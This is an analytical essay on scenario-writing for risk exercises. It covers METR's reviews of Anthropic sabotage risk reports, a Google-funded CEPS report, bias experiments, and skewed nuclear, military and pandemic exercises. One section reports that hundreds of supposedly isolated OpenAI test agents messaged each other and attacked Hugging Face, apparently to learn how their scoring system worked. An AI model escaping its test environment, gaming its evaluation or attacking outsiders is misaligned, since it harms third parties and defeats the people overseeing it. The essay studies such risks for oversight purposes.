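Some developers publish risk reports, in which they argue that a particular model is safe enough, and a few let outsiders check the argument. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. The first was a pilot report on sabotage, which Anthropic defined as misaligned autonomous actions by an AI system that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

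METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that Anthropic judged the risk from its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to be very low but not negligible. Anthropic based this judgment on nine pathways, which are short scenarios in which sabotage inside or outside the company helps bring about a catastrophe. METR read redacted and unredacted drafts, along with other material from Anthropic, and agreed with the overall assessment.

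Anthropic published METR's review together with one by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team. The report's authors largely agreed with both reviews and listed some possible improvements in an appendix, though they did not accept every concern. They thought more discussion would have resolved some of the disagreements, but they preferred to publish without waiting for a consensus. Readers could therefore see the reviewers' unresolved objections.

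METR's staff distinguished this kind of review from a full third-party assessment, in which outsiders build the case for risk or safety themselves. In the pilot, Anthropic chose the pathways and made the argument, and METR judged it. METR could have pointed out a missing pathway, but it was working from Anthropic's list.

The next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, changed during the review. METR (2026) reviewed one version dated 11 February and another received on 3 March, and expected Anthropic to update the public text to resemble the second. It explained the differences between its two reviews in an appendix and promised a further update if Anthropic made any other change that affected METR's opinions. This helps readers follow the revisions, although the review did not necessarily cause them.

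METR (2026) also examined what Anthropic had removed from the public version. It considered the scope of the redactions, Anthropic's reasons for them, whether the missing text matters to the conclusions, and the balance between the company's legitimate interests and the public's interest in transparency. METR tried to mark where its own conclusions depended on non-public evidence. Readers still have to trust METR on those points, but they no longer have to rely on Anthropic alone.

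METR's clearest objection to a developer's choice of scenarios concerned Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. One section of the report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed little catastrophic risk from automating AI research. METR thought this argument missed the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it (*Updated Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section*, 2026).

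Suppose researchers need twelve months to develop their next model, and AI assistance cuts this to six. People still do essential parts of the work, so research is not fully automated, but the staff who test the model and the governments that regulate it have half as long to prepare. A company that waits for full automation before worrying could miss this change.

METR also doubted Anthropic's survey evidence, because METR's earlier research had found it difficult to get well-calibrated answers to similar surveys. Both objections appear in METR's updated review, which accounts for the changes it expected Anthropic to make, so those changes did not resolve them. METR had also reviewed the earlier text, and it published both reviews (METR, 2026). By then Anthropic also had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to which the section did not apply.

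METR had a larger role in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which it wrote itself. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR reported more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier external evaluations, and it wants the whole industry to adopt similar periodic assessments. This arrangement gives an outsider much of the authorship, but the companies chose to take part, and METR depended on their staff for information.

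### Google and the CEPS foresight report

A developer can also fund an organisation that writes scenarios, without writing any itself. Aires Gomes, Crichton-Miller and colleagues (2025) describe two futures for AI in Europe in 2045 in *Building a European AI Ecosystem of Excellence*. They all work at CEPS, a think tank in Brussels, and the report is part of a larger CEPS project that began in January 2024.

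CEPS's web page for the project, *European Ecosystem of Excellence in AI*, lists "Google Foundation", apparently as the funder. In *Seizing the AI opportunity in Europe*, Google named CEPS as one of the first European recipients of a €5 million fund from Google.org, its philanthropic arm. The two pages probably refer to the same money, but neither confirms this.

CEPS kept control of the main decisions about the scenarios. Its researchers chose four variables: whether global governance of AI is coordinated or fragmented, whether markets or governments direct research, whether AI capabilities grow exponentially or level off, and whether AI automates jobs or assists workers. They also outlined eight partial scenarios, four about global conditions and four about work.

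Fifteen outside experts and six from CEPS then developed the outlines in a two-day workshop. They influenced the content, because each group checked the other's scenarios for faulty logic, and the groups substantially changed several of their scenarios in response. Two of the named participants worked at LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. No named participant was listed as working for Google, but three people from the education, technology and public sectors remained anonymous.

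The report's account of its method does not mention Google either. Google's main visible role was at the project's closing conference, where CEPS's *Final Conference* (2025) agenda lists a member of Google's public affairs staff as a speaker. CEPS says that it takes no positions on issues and has diverse funding sources. It also says that its roughly 170 members, from many industries and associations, help to test whether its policy recommendations are feasible. Members can therefore comment on CEPS's work in general, but this is not evidence that Google saw or changed this report.

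The finished scenarios do not consistently favour a technology company. Four variables with two values each give 16 combinations, and CEPS chose two for detailed policy work. In one, markets direct research, AI advances quickly and many jobs disappear. In the other, governments direct research, AI advances slowly and mostly assists workers. Neither scenario covers fast progress under government direction or stagnation in commercial research. A reader could conclude that public control slows research, and a commercial developer might welcome that conclusion.

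However, the experts at the workshop voted on which conditions belonged together and criticised the market-led futures. They expected power to concentrate in a few companies, and those who worked on the fast scenario doubted that democratic governments could redistribute wealth quickly enough. CEPS reversed the governance variable in the two scenarios to avoid caricature, so the fast, market-led future has coordinated global rules.

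Google's interest is easier to see in the question behind the project. CEPS wanted to help AI spread sustainably through the European economy, and a company that sells AI gains when policymakers discuss how to do that. But CEPS and many European governments had their own reasons to ask the question. The available evidence therefore shows organisational independence and some financial dependence, but it does not show that the money altered the text.

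### Did anyone describe the Hugging Face attack in advance?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report found that a swarm of its agents had probably carried out the attack. METR also investigated and reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring system worked. Common Dreams reported that experts called the incident a classic example of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that differ from what people want.

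The incident is a limited test of scenarios written beforehand. The EU Code already covered the general danger by listing both loss of control and cyber offence. Samwald and colleagues also wanted companies to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development. But the Code contains no scenario in which agents under evaluation attack an outside company, because it leaves developers to write the scenarios.

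The Code requires a company to complete the full risk assessment before it puts a model on the EU market. Until then, the company can rely on simpler tests at points it has chosen. A model acting as an agent could therefore attack somebody during development, before its developer has finished writing scenarios about it.

If an agent broke into a company to study a scoring system, Anthropic's definition of sabotage would cover the attack only if it contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. The attack might do real damage without meeting that condition. Anthropic's report was about its own models, so it can't show what OpenAI had anticipated.

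A proper comparison would use each developer's safety framework as it stood on 10 July 2026, the day before the attack began. A reader would check whether it describes agents that escape from a test and attack another organisation. They would count general references to cyberattacks or loss of control separately, because these could cover many different events and might not lead anyone to secure the test environment.

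If the description were missing, the published framework would contain no specific warning of such an attack for staff and regulators. People inside the company might still have considered it, since developers also have unpublished threat models. The omission would not show self-interest either, because the authors might have failed to imagine the attack or thought that a broader category already covered it.

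By October 2026, according to Axios, AI companies were considering a scenario in which a swarm of agents escapes from an internal test environment, though something very similar had already happened. RAND's Robot Insurgency had included an attack by uncontrolled agents more than a year before that October, but a company that had prepared for it might still not have checked how well its own tests were isolated. We could conclude little about independent authors from a gap in developers' scenarios without a similar check of what independent authors wrote.

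### What insiders know

Insiders could have written a much more useful scenario about the Hugging Face attack than outsiders, because insiders had access to the details of the test. An outsider might have imagined agents escaping from an evaluation, but OpenAI staff could find out how the isolation worked, which network connections remained open and how many agents were running. With those facts, an author can describe a specific weakness that engineers can check and fix.

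Developers also learn about new capabilities and near misses before anyone else. Samwald and colleagues warn that information about a serious incident is often scattered, and some of it may be lost or overwritten by the time a company notices the problem. Outside authors who arrive months later may have to work from an incomplete record. Some details must stay private, because a precise public account of a weakness could help an attacker.

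METR's work supports this argument. Even to give an outside judgement, METR needed unredacted drafts, other non-public evidence and time from company staff. Audit laws and embedded evaluators could give outsiders more of this access, but an insider would still have to explain how the systems work.

Insiders' access to facts is a weaker reason to let them decide alone which dangers to include. In its objection about partly automated research, METR pointed out a possibility that Anthropic's argument had left out. A careful outsider could have noticed the omission from the published text alone.

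## Why might a responding party write a skewed scenario?

Skew needs a cause that keeps pushing scenarios in the same direction. Authors may soften a test so that they pass it, believe what suits them, plan around the tools they already own, or leave out what they cannot safely write down. An organisation may also miss a danger because nobody thought of it, but random oversights like that are not skew.

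### What happens when three crises go missing

Suppose that ten crises are equally likely and a developer can handle seven of them. If its exercises cover all ten, its pass rate is 70%. If it leaves out the three it can't handle, its pass rate rises to 100%, but the chance that it can handle the next real crisis is still 70%. A regulator who sees only the pass rate would think the developer had improved.

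If the developer drew seven of the ten crises at random, it would still pass 70% on average, so a shorter list does not by itself raise the pass rate. There are 120 ways to choose seven crises from ten, and only one leaves out all three failures, so a random draw would produce a perfect score once in 120 times. An auditor who knew the developer's weak points could use a calculation like this to judge whether an omission looks accidental.

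The developer also loses the practice of rehearsing the three hard crises. If that practice had led staff to fix two of them, readiness would have risen to 90%. A developer can also score 100% without dropping any crises, for example by keeping the stolen-model crisis but having an alarm go off in the first minute. Checking which crises the set covers would not catch that change.

### Four causes and their traces

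In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Suppose a developer's scenarios include no crisis in which its own agents attack another company during a test. Any of the four causes could explain this gap, and each should leave different evidence. The example is hypothetical and is not a claim about OpenAI's own scenarios.

In deliberate softening, somebody knows that the test environment is poorly isolated, expects the exercise to go badly and removes the crisis from the scenario. If this happened, the crisis should appear in an early draft and disappear after a dry run or a worrying internal review. Other late changes should also favour the developer, and there should be more of them when more depends on the result. If an outsider asked the writers in confidence how likely the crisis was, they would give a higher probability than their scenarios imply.

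Motivated reasoning can skew a scenario without any intent to mislead. People scrutinize unwelcome evidence more than welcome evidence, and so reach the conclusion they prefer. The authors want the isolation to work, so they treat one successful check as proof and one near miss as a fluke. Their drafts would show no sign of deliberate skewing, because the authors would never have included the crisis or would have rejected it early as far-fetched. Their confidential estimates would match what they wrote. The skew would show up only if people with no stake read the same evidence and judged the crisis more likely.

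A developer may also write scenarios around the defences it already has. Suppose it has filters against misuse, a team that investigates criminals and a procedure for closing accounts, but no department responsible for agents that escape from a test. Its staff write about criminals because they have to rehearse those procedures. The list of scenarios would then resemble the organisation chart, and it would grow when the company hired a team or bought a tool, even if the danger had stayed the same. The scenarios could still be hard enough for the company to fail several of them.

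Finally, an organisation won't put some things in writing. A company's lawyers may fear that a court would treat a scenario as proof that the company knew of a danger. Its sales staff may worry about customers reading it, and a ministry may refuse to name an ally as the attacker. In such cases, staff would discuss the danger in meetings but keep the document vague or omit the danger, or they would keep a fuller version under legal privilege or classification. METR's check of what Anthropic had removed from a public risk report was one way to look for such a difference.

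Different motives for skewing a scenario can leave similar evidence. A manager who wants to pass the exercise might delete a crisis from a late draft, but so might a lawyer who fears a lawsuit. It would help to find out whether the organisation removed the crisis altogether or moved it to a restricted version, which would let staff keep rehearsing it while withholding the information from the public.

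### Experiments on self-serving judgement

Motivated reasoning is the easiest of the four to study in a laboratory, because researchers can give people a stake at random and measure how it affects their judgement. The economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein ran a series of such experiments with colleagues, using a lawsuit from Texas. In the case, a motorcyclist sues a car driver for $100,000 after a collision that no witness saw. The driver had been drinking earlier that day, but the evidence conflicts on whether the alcohol affected him.

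In the 1993 experiment, 80 undergraduates and 80 law students read the same case file and were randomly assigned to a side. They predicted what a judge would award and said what settlement they would consider fair from a neutral point of view. *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) reports that the plaintiffs' predictions were on average $14,527 higher than the defendants', and their fair settlement figures were $17,709 higher. These gaps are large compared with the $30,560 award in the experiment. Students also remembered more arguments for their own side than for the other. Negotiations were more likely to fail when a pair's estimates were further apart.

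In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and two colleagues varied only when students learned their role, because quarrelsome people might both make extreme predictions and refuse to settle. Half of the students learned their role before reading the file. The others read the file and gave their estimates first, then learned their role just before negotiating. Landeo explains in a review of this research, *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions* (2014), that the researchers promised not to show anyone's estimates to the other side, so students had no reason to bluff. Students also received a small bonus for an accurate prediction.

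When students knew their role before reading, the plaintiffs' estimates were significantly higher than the defendants'. The negotiation results are more telling, because students who read first had no side to favour yet. Pairs who knew their roles from the start settled less often and took longer when they did settle. According to Autor's (2006) lecture notes *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, the researchers hypothesised that people find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made. Someone who writes scenarios for their own employer, like the students who knew their role first, always knows their side before reading the evidence.

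Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Telling students their role early again reduced settlements, but by much less, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured a model with no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still call the replication successful because the effect was in the same direction and the way students weighed the legal arguments in their own favour fully accounted for the link between early roles and failed settlements. That verdict is generous, and the 1995 result alone is not a reliable guide to the size of the effect.

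Stark and Milyavsky gave the case to 468 students at 12 American law schools, this time as lawyers for one side, and raised all the sums of money by half. Among students who received no help in correcting their bias, plaintiffs' lawyers predicted awards $8,172 higher than defendants' lawyers did. If roles made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear about 7% of the time, so this is weak evidence. The gap in what they considered fair was $16,351, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. Relative to the spread of individual answers, the fairness gap was about as large as in 1993, while the prediction gap had shrunk by almost half. Stark and Milyavsky had changed several things at once, including the wording of the fairness question and the prizes for accuracy, so it is hard to know why.

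A judgment of what is fair, unlike a prediction of an award, can't be checked against an answer that someone will later reveal. Most decisions about scenarios, such as whether a crisis is plausible enough to include, seem closer to the fairness question. If so, the bias in fairness judgments, the more persistent of the two, may be the relevant one, but no one in these experiments wrote a scenario.

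Rewards and warnings did little to reduce the bias. In *Role Induced Bias in Court* (2012), Engel and Glockner offered students 100 euros for correctly predicting a court's ruling, but those playing prosecutor or defence counsel remained biased, according to Stark and Milyavsky. Engel and Glockner also describe an experiment by Simon and colleagues in which participants believed that the judge had already decided, so they had nobody left to persuade. Their own verdicts still leaned towards the side they had been playing.

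In earlier work, telling people about the bias had changed nothing, because they expected their opponents to have it and thought themselves immune. Asking people to list the weaknesses in their own case worked better. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) had half of a group of 98 business students do this before negotiating. The average gap between the two sides' predictions was $4,676 for these students and $21,783 for the rest, and 4% of their pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others.

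But the instructions also told plaintiffs that judges often award less than they expect, and told defendants the opposite. Some students may have changed their estimates because of that hint rather than their list. Stark and Milyavsky's modified version removed the gap in predictions but left a gap of $15,684 in what the two sides considered fair. They also mention a study in which listing weaknesses did not reduce overconfidence among lawyers in real cases. A developer that asks its own authors to list the company's weaknesses might therefore get better probability estimates but still leave out the crises it considers unreasonable.

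The closest parallel to choosing scenarios comes from wage bargaining. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a field study that asked teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania which other districts were comparable to their own. Like a scenario author, each side chose from a long list of possible cases. Unions gain from naming districts that pay well, and boards from naming districts that pay less. The study found a self-serving bias in their choices. Autor points out that the study was not an experiment, that other factors may explain the differences, and that the negotiators may have answered strategically. The study therefore cannot distinguish motivated reasoning from deliberate distortion.

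### Skew can make a scenario harsher

In the Texas case, plaintiffs and defendants read the same file but leaned in opposite directions. A responding party could likewise lean towards mild or severe scenarios, depending on what it stands to gain.

A ministry that faces the same ten crises and can handle seven of them might want a bigger budget. It could rehearse the three it would fail and only two of the others. It would then pass 40% of its rehearsals, although it can handle 70% of the crises, and it could present the result to the finance ministry as proof that it needs more staff. An organisation might even prefer a crisis that nobody could handle, because it would not be blamed for failing.

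Companies can gain from severe scenarios too. Suppose one developer has already paid for excellent security and its smaller rivals have not. A frightening scenario about a model stolen from a careless laboratory strengthens the case for a law requiring such security from everyone. The law would cost this developer almost nothing and its rivals a great deal. The scenario could still be realistic and the law a good idea, so the developer's motive is a reason to check the scenario rather than reject it.

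The same company may write severe scenarios for legislators and mild ones for the auditors who judge its own safeguards. A single scenario can also be severe in one respect and mild in another. The rehearsals Axios described, for example, involve a severe attack but start too late to test prevention. Readers should therefore ask which conclusion would benefit the author, not only whether the scenario is easy, and compare the scenarios the author showed to different audiences at about the same time.

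### Don't responders want hard exercises?

A responding party may have an incentive to write an easy scenario when outsiders see the grade or when a failure would mainly harm other people. Otherwise, it often has good reason to find its weaknesses before a real crisis, because it would suffer the losses itself. For example, a developer would lose its lead over competitors if thieves copied its best model, so it gains nothing from an easy exercise when it rehearses the theft in private.

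| | Developer bears most of the losses | Others bear most of the losses |
|---|---|---|
| Results stay private | Good reason to want a hard exercise | No reason to soften it, but little reason to pay for a hard one |
| Developer publishes its grade | Reason to run a hard exercise in private and an easy one in public | Strongest reason to soften |

Suppose a demanding exercise, including the repairs that follow, costs $1 million and lowers the chance of a $1 billion disaster by two percentage points. The exercise saves society $20 million on average. If the developer would bear only 4% of the damage, it would save just $800,000 on average, less than the exercise costs. It would skip the exercise even if no one wanted to deceive the public. Liability law can change this calculation by making the developer pay for more of the harm.

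Publishing a grade does not always encourage developers to soften the scenario. If a regulator graded them on how many serious weaknesses they found and fixed, an exercise in which everything went well would earn them no credit. Developers might respond by finding weaknesses that are easy to fix, so somebody would still have to judge which ones were serious.

The objection is much less convincing against motivated reasoning than against deliberate softening, because people can misjudge losses that they will bear themselves. Students in the bargaining experiments paid legal fees for every five minutes without a settlement, and many still held out. Landeo describes a mathematical model, which she built with Nikitin and Izmalkov, in which potential defendants who expect courts to favour them spend less on preventing accidents, so accidents become more likely. This result is theoretical, but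 it shows how a party that faces real losses could still prepare too little.

The employee who writes an exercise may also have different interests from the organisation. Even if a company keeps the results from the public, its executives may use them to decide who gets promoted. A security manager whose team is being tested may therefore have a reason to write an easy scenario, and if a crisis comes three years later, the manager may have left.

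## Have responding parties skewed scenarios in other fields?

Auditors, regulators and participants have documented several skewed scenarios in American nuclear power, the US military and British pandemic planning. In each case, a responding party wrote the scenario, commented on it or ran the exercise. The skew is usually easier to establish than its cause, because changes that suited the responding party often had a practical reason too.

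These cases can't show how common skew is, because failures and disputes attract investigators. Suppose organisations run 1,000 exercises and skew 50 of them. If investigators examine half of the skewed exercises and only 2% of the others, they will look at 25 skewed exercises and 19 sound ones. More than half of the published cases would then involve skew, although only 5% of all exercises were skewed.

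### The attack that nuclear plants must defeat

American nuclear power plants have private guards, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides what kind of attack those guards must be able to stop. Its standard, called the design basis threat, specifies the number of attackers, their weapons and training, and the size of any vehicle bomb. Analysts on the NRC's staff draft the standard from intelligence reports, and the commissioners vote on it. The plants' owners have to respond to the standard but don't write it. However, the NRC asked them to comment on a draft when it toughened the standard after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

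In *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compares three versions of that draft: the one the staff circulated in January 2003, the one they sent to the commissioners that April, and the one the commissioners approved.

The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), which represents the industry, objected to the size of the vehicle bomb. It argued that such a large bomb was improbable, that the authorities would probably detect it, and that some plants had too little land to place barriers far enough away. The staff then cut the bomb to the size NEI had proposed. NEI also objected to several weapons. It wrote that one would make the plants' bullet-resistant shielding obsolete, and that another would cost $1 million to $7 million per site to defend against, plus up to $2 million a year. The staff removed some of them.

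The commissioners removed two more weapons, although the staff had good evidence for including them. One had turned up in weapons caches in the United States, and the other appeared in captured terrorist training videos. The commissioners gave no reason in the memo recording their decision. In a written comment, one commissioner called them weapons of an "enemy of the United States", and NRC regulations do not require plants to defend against such an enemy. Another agreed that their use had become more likely, but first wanted to know whether private guards could reasonably be expected to cope.

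The industry did not get everything it wanted. NEI estimated that defending against a violent insider would cost up to $8 million per site for equipment and $5 million a year for staff. The NRC kept the insider in the standard but let plants reduce the risk through background checks, drug tests and other monitoring. It also kept the number of attackers its staff had recommended.

NRC officials told GAO that the changes came from further analysis of the intelligence and of what defences were reasonable, not from the industry's objections. GAO found that the staff had made changes the industry recommended even though the intelligence had not changed. It did not say that the industry had caused them, only that there was an appearance and possibility of influence. Brian, of the Project on Government Oversight, an advocacy group, went further, telling Congress that the audit detailed "inappropriate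 influence".

The bomb size is the strongest sign of the industry's influence, because a fresh analysis would be unlikely to arrive at NEI's figure without NEI's help. But the smaller size was defensible, since officials at the NRC and the Department of Energy said that most terrorist vehicle bombs had been even smaller. The industry's comments probably changed the standard, but they did not necessarily make it worse.

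The Department of Energy, a responding party, wrote a harsher scenario for itself than the NRC wrote for private companies, though the comparison is rough. The department sets a standard attack for its own facilities that hold radioactive material. It used intelligence similar to the NRC's to choose the number of attackers, but its standard included weapons that the NRC left out. One possible reason for the harsher standard is that the department defends its sites with public money, while the companies had to pay for their own guards.

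GAO accepted that the commissioners should consider what private guards can reasonably do, but objected that they had no stated criteria for deciding this. Without criteria, it is hard to separate what attackers might bring from what a company should have to stop. If a plausible weapon is too much for private guards, the police or the armed forces need to plan for it, and leaving it out of the standard could hide that need.

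The omissions matter more because the standard also limits the mock attacks the NRC stages to test the plants. The attackers may normally use only the numbers, weapons and tactics in the standard, so a plant could pass every inspection without being tested against a weapon the commissioners had removed.

In its reply, the NRC said it had sought comments before its analysts had finished because it wanted to move quickly after the 2001 attacks. It had since gone back to doing the analysis first. It rejected detailed criteria because they could restrict the commissioners, who, it argued, already explained their decisions in their votes. GAO also wanted an office other than the analysts' own to handle the industry's comments. An update to GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* records that the NRC gave this job to other branches.

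### Emergency drills that became predictable

Nuclear plants also rehearse accidents, with a major exercise every two years. Here the operators do write the scenarios, together with state and local agencies that then take part alongside the plant's staff. The NRC inspects the operator's performance, and FEMA evaluates the agencies.

By 2011 the NRC had concluded that these scenarios had become predictable. NRC's *Enhancements to Emergency Preparedness Regulations* (2011) lists four features that appeared in almost all of them:

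- The staff cannot bring the accident under control before radiation escapes.
- The release starts after the operator has declared a general emergency, the highest of four levels.
- The release stops before the exercise ends.
- The emergency rises through the levels one at a time.

These scenarios were severe, always ending in a large release of radiation, but they were easy for experienced staff, who knew what would happen next. NRC (2012) explained that plant staff and local officials had become so used to evacuations that they ordered them long before the available information supported the decision. In a real emergency, an unnecessary evacuation could kill people in road accidents.

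The usual scenarios also left out deliberate attacks. During an attack, staff might have to shelter from gunfire, treat many wounded colleagues, or repair equipment in a building that is on fire or that guards have not yet secured. Operators and local agencies had not practised these tasks in their regular drills.

The evidence of skew is strong here, because the regulator had watched the exercises for years and found the same features in almost all of them. The evidence that the operators' self-interest caused it is much weaker. The NRC's explanation is instead that operators knew what the evaluators expected and wrote scenarios that displayed every key function in a form that was easy to evaluate. If no radiation escapes, for example, the teams that measure it and protect the public have little to demonstrate. Operators who wanted an easy pass would also have liked predictable scenarios,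 but the evaluators' expectations alone could have produced them.

Good results in these drills may have made operators seem better prepared than they were. Operators reported that they classified emergencies well in drills, but between 2000 and 2009 the NRC identified 13 real situations in which an operator declared an emergency too late or not at all. The NRC does not say how many emergencies operators declared on time, so the 13 cases don't give a failure rate. The NRC also thought the delays might have happened because no regulation set a time limit, so predictable drills are only one possible cause.

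The new rule requires more varied scenarios, including some with attackers and some accidents in which no radiation escapes. Operators still write the scenarios, but they must send them to the NRC at least 60 days before the exercise, which gives the regulator time to notice a repeated storyline.

The industry had already done some of this work voluntarily. Every operator of a nuclear power plant had promised a better programme of drills, and NEI had written guidance for a drill involving an attack. The NRC endorsed that guidance for a pilot. NEI therefore helped to make one scenario harder, although it had argued for a smaller vehicle bomb in another. The NRC still wanted a rule, because it could not force companies to continue a voluntary programme.

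### Millennium Challenge 2002

In July and August 2002, U.S. Joint Forces Command ran an exercise called Millennium Challenge to assess a new way of fighting that it had developed, "rapid decisive operations". The idea was to win quickly by combining better information with military, diplomatic and economic pressure. More than 13,500 service members took part at 25 locations, and computers simulated other forces. The exercise cost $250 million, according to the National Security Archive (2024).

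The exercise was set in 2007. The Blue team played the American force. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps lieutenant general, commanded the Red team, which played a hostile force in the Persian Gulf. He wrote a report on 12 August 2002, and the Pentagon first made part of it public in 2024, eleven years after receiving a request for it.

Van Riper's *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002) describes limits that favoured Blue from the start. Red could not begin a significant attack between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m., because Blue lacked the staff to operate around the clock. For a time, the night rules let Blue's ground forces start combat but not Red's. Blue also had equipment that did not yet exist. By Van Riper's count, it fired 67 more missile interceptors than would have been available even if the first delivery had arrived a year early.

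The dispute that made the exercise famous began when Red struck first. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience of surface warfare reviewed the simulated attack and judged that it had destroyed or disabled major warships and four amphibious ships. The group controlling the exercise ruled that Blue had lost only four ships, none of them major warships or amphibious ships. Van Riper writes that the group based its figures on the "minimal ships needed" for Blue to continue. The simulation had wrongly favoured Red by preventing some of Blue's missiles from shooting down air-launched missiles, but the naval officer removed only one ship from his list of losses after correcting for this.

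From 29 July, the exercise director gave instructions directly to Van Riper's chief of staff. The control group told Red's air defences to switch on their radars so Blue could find and destroy them. If that failed, the controllers would turn off any that remained. They also had Red's troops surrender on two of four disputed islands because Blue could not gather enough forces to attack all four. When Blue could not find the Red commander, the controllers scripted his location each day until Blue killed him on 9 August, as planned.

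Many of these decisions had plausible practical reasons. Real troops were due to carry out landings and other live events on a fixed schedule, and the simulated battle had to match them. Red wanted to shoot down American transport aircraft, but the controllers refused because the computer that tracked Blue's deployment had too little memory to stop or change its run. When Red asked to use chemical weapons, the director first said this did not fit the Red commander's character. The controllers later said Blue's response would require a higher level of secrecy than the exercise had.

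If these had been random practical problems, some of the solutions should have helped Red. At least one in Van Riper's report did, when the exercise director reversed a ruling that had stopped Red from hiding the relationship between its political and military leaders. But most of the solutions he describes helped Blue. He is a partisan witness who had lost control of his own team and could not see Blue's side during play, but he wrote within days, quoted the controllers' messages, and rated several of the problems as minor.

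The official accounts do not contradict his main point. U.S. Joint Forces Command called the exercise its most extensive and realistic assessment so far. However, Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002* notes that the command, in its own review, acknowledged limits on free play that ensured a Blue victory. Vice Admiral Marty Mayer said the organisers had constrained Van Riper in some parts to keep the experiment and the exercise moving. A command spokesman nevertheless claimed the exercise had validated all the major concepts.

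I find Van Riper's argument more convincing. Organisers may need to script a victory so that thousands of people can practise what comes next, but they can't use that victory as evidence that their concept works. He thought they could present the exercise only as training. The command's plan for analysing the results had a related weakness. It counted "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of the concept as success, but not rejection.

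There is therefore strong evidence that the command's control changed the result. It is less clear how much the command was protecting its concept and how much it was protecting its schedule. It had an interest in both, and a separate game without live troops would have made it possible to distinguish the two motives. An AI company that used one event both to train its staff and to test its emergency plan would face a similar conflict.

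### British pandemic planning

The British government wrote the scenarios for its pandemic plans and was also responsible for carrying out those plans. The first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, published in July 2024, concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Its only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza, and the government largely abandoned it when Covid-19 arrived.

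The planners' scenario was a severe influenza pandemic that could kill hundreds of thousands of people in Britain. But they planned mainly to cope with the illness and deaths, and gave too little thought to preventing the disease from spreading or to the social and economic effects of the response itself. The scenario therefore did not require them to answer difficult questions, such as how a government would isolate large numbers of people or close schools for months.

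In 2016, health officials held an exercise about MERS, which is caused by another coronavirus, and discussed quarantine and contact tracing. The Inquiry found that the government had not learned enough from its past exercises. In this case, the government did not give the danger it had rehearsed enough weight in the national strategy.

The Inquiry criticised planning around a single "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each danger and recommended assessing a wider range. It found that ministers had heard too narrow a range of scientific opinion and had not challenged it enough, and that advisers lacked the freedom to dissent and their advice often suffered from groupthink. The Inquiry recommended bringing in experts from outside government and regularly using red teams, groups assigned to attack a plan's assumptions. It also called for a national pandemic exercise at least every three years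 and an independent statutory body to advise on preparedness.

These findings support the case for outside challenge, but are weak evidence that the government's self-interest caused the skew. The Inquiry described shared assumptions and poor organisation, not officials who wanted an easy test. Many of the scientists who advised the government also worked at universities, so they were at least partly independent, but they had not solved the problem. The Inquiry also knew which disease had arrived, whereas a body that recommended planning for many kinds of pandemic in 2011 would have had to justify the cost without that knowledge.

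### Hurricane Pam

A good scenario does not guarantee a good response. In July 2004, FEMA paid a contractor, Innovative Emergency Management, to run an exercise in Louisiana about a fictional storm, Hurricane Pam. About 300 local, state and federal officials took part. In the scenario, a slow hurricane sent water over the levees and flooded New Orleans, and more than a million people had to leave their homes. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city in August 2005.

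The exercise closely resembled Katrina, but it assumed that water would flow over the floodwalls and levees, when in fact they failed. Officials had worked through problems they would soon face, including search and rescue, medical care and temporary shelter. But the response to Katrina was still slow and badly coordinated, and many people without the means to leave stayed behind in the flooded city.

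*A Failure of Initiative*, a 2006 report by a House of Representatives committee, found that governments had only partly acted on the lessons of the exercise. The resulting plans were unfinished when Katrina struck. Finishing them required someone to pay for further work, assign responsibilities and arrange the buses, and a more accurate scenario or a more independent author would not have changed that.

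FEMA was a responding party, but it commissioned a scenario, Hurricane Pam, that its own organisation could not handle. The contractor was only partly independent, because it depended on FEMA for payment. Like the Ottawa workshop, Pam counts against the idea that responding parties always soften their scenarios. It also shows why investigators should not judge a scenario's author by how well the real response went. Anyone who looked only at what happened in New Orleans might have blamed the scenario for later failures.

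## When insiders and outsiders estimate the same thing, who is less biased?

Outside forecasters are usually less biased than the ministries whose budgets depend on the forecast. But the gap varies widely between countries, and some of it may exist because well-run countries are more likely to set up outside bodies. The evidence comes from routine estimates, so it doesn't depend on investigators having noticed a failure. Finance ministries forecast growth and deficits every year, and outside bodies often forecast the same numbers. American banks and their regulator also estimate losses from the same hypothetical recession.

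### Bias and accuracy

The error in a forecast of economic growth is the forecast minus the growth that followed, so a positive error means the forecast was too optimistic. A forecaster's bias is the average of these signed errors over many years. In this invented example, a ministry and an outside institute each forecast growth, in percent, for four years.

| Year | Actual growth | Ministry's forecast | Ministry's error | Institute's forecast | Institute's error |
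|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.5 | +0.5 | 4.0 | +2.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.5 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.5 | +0.5 | 4.0 | +1.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.5 | +0.5 | 1.0 | −1.0 |

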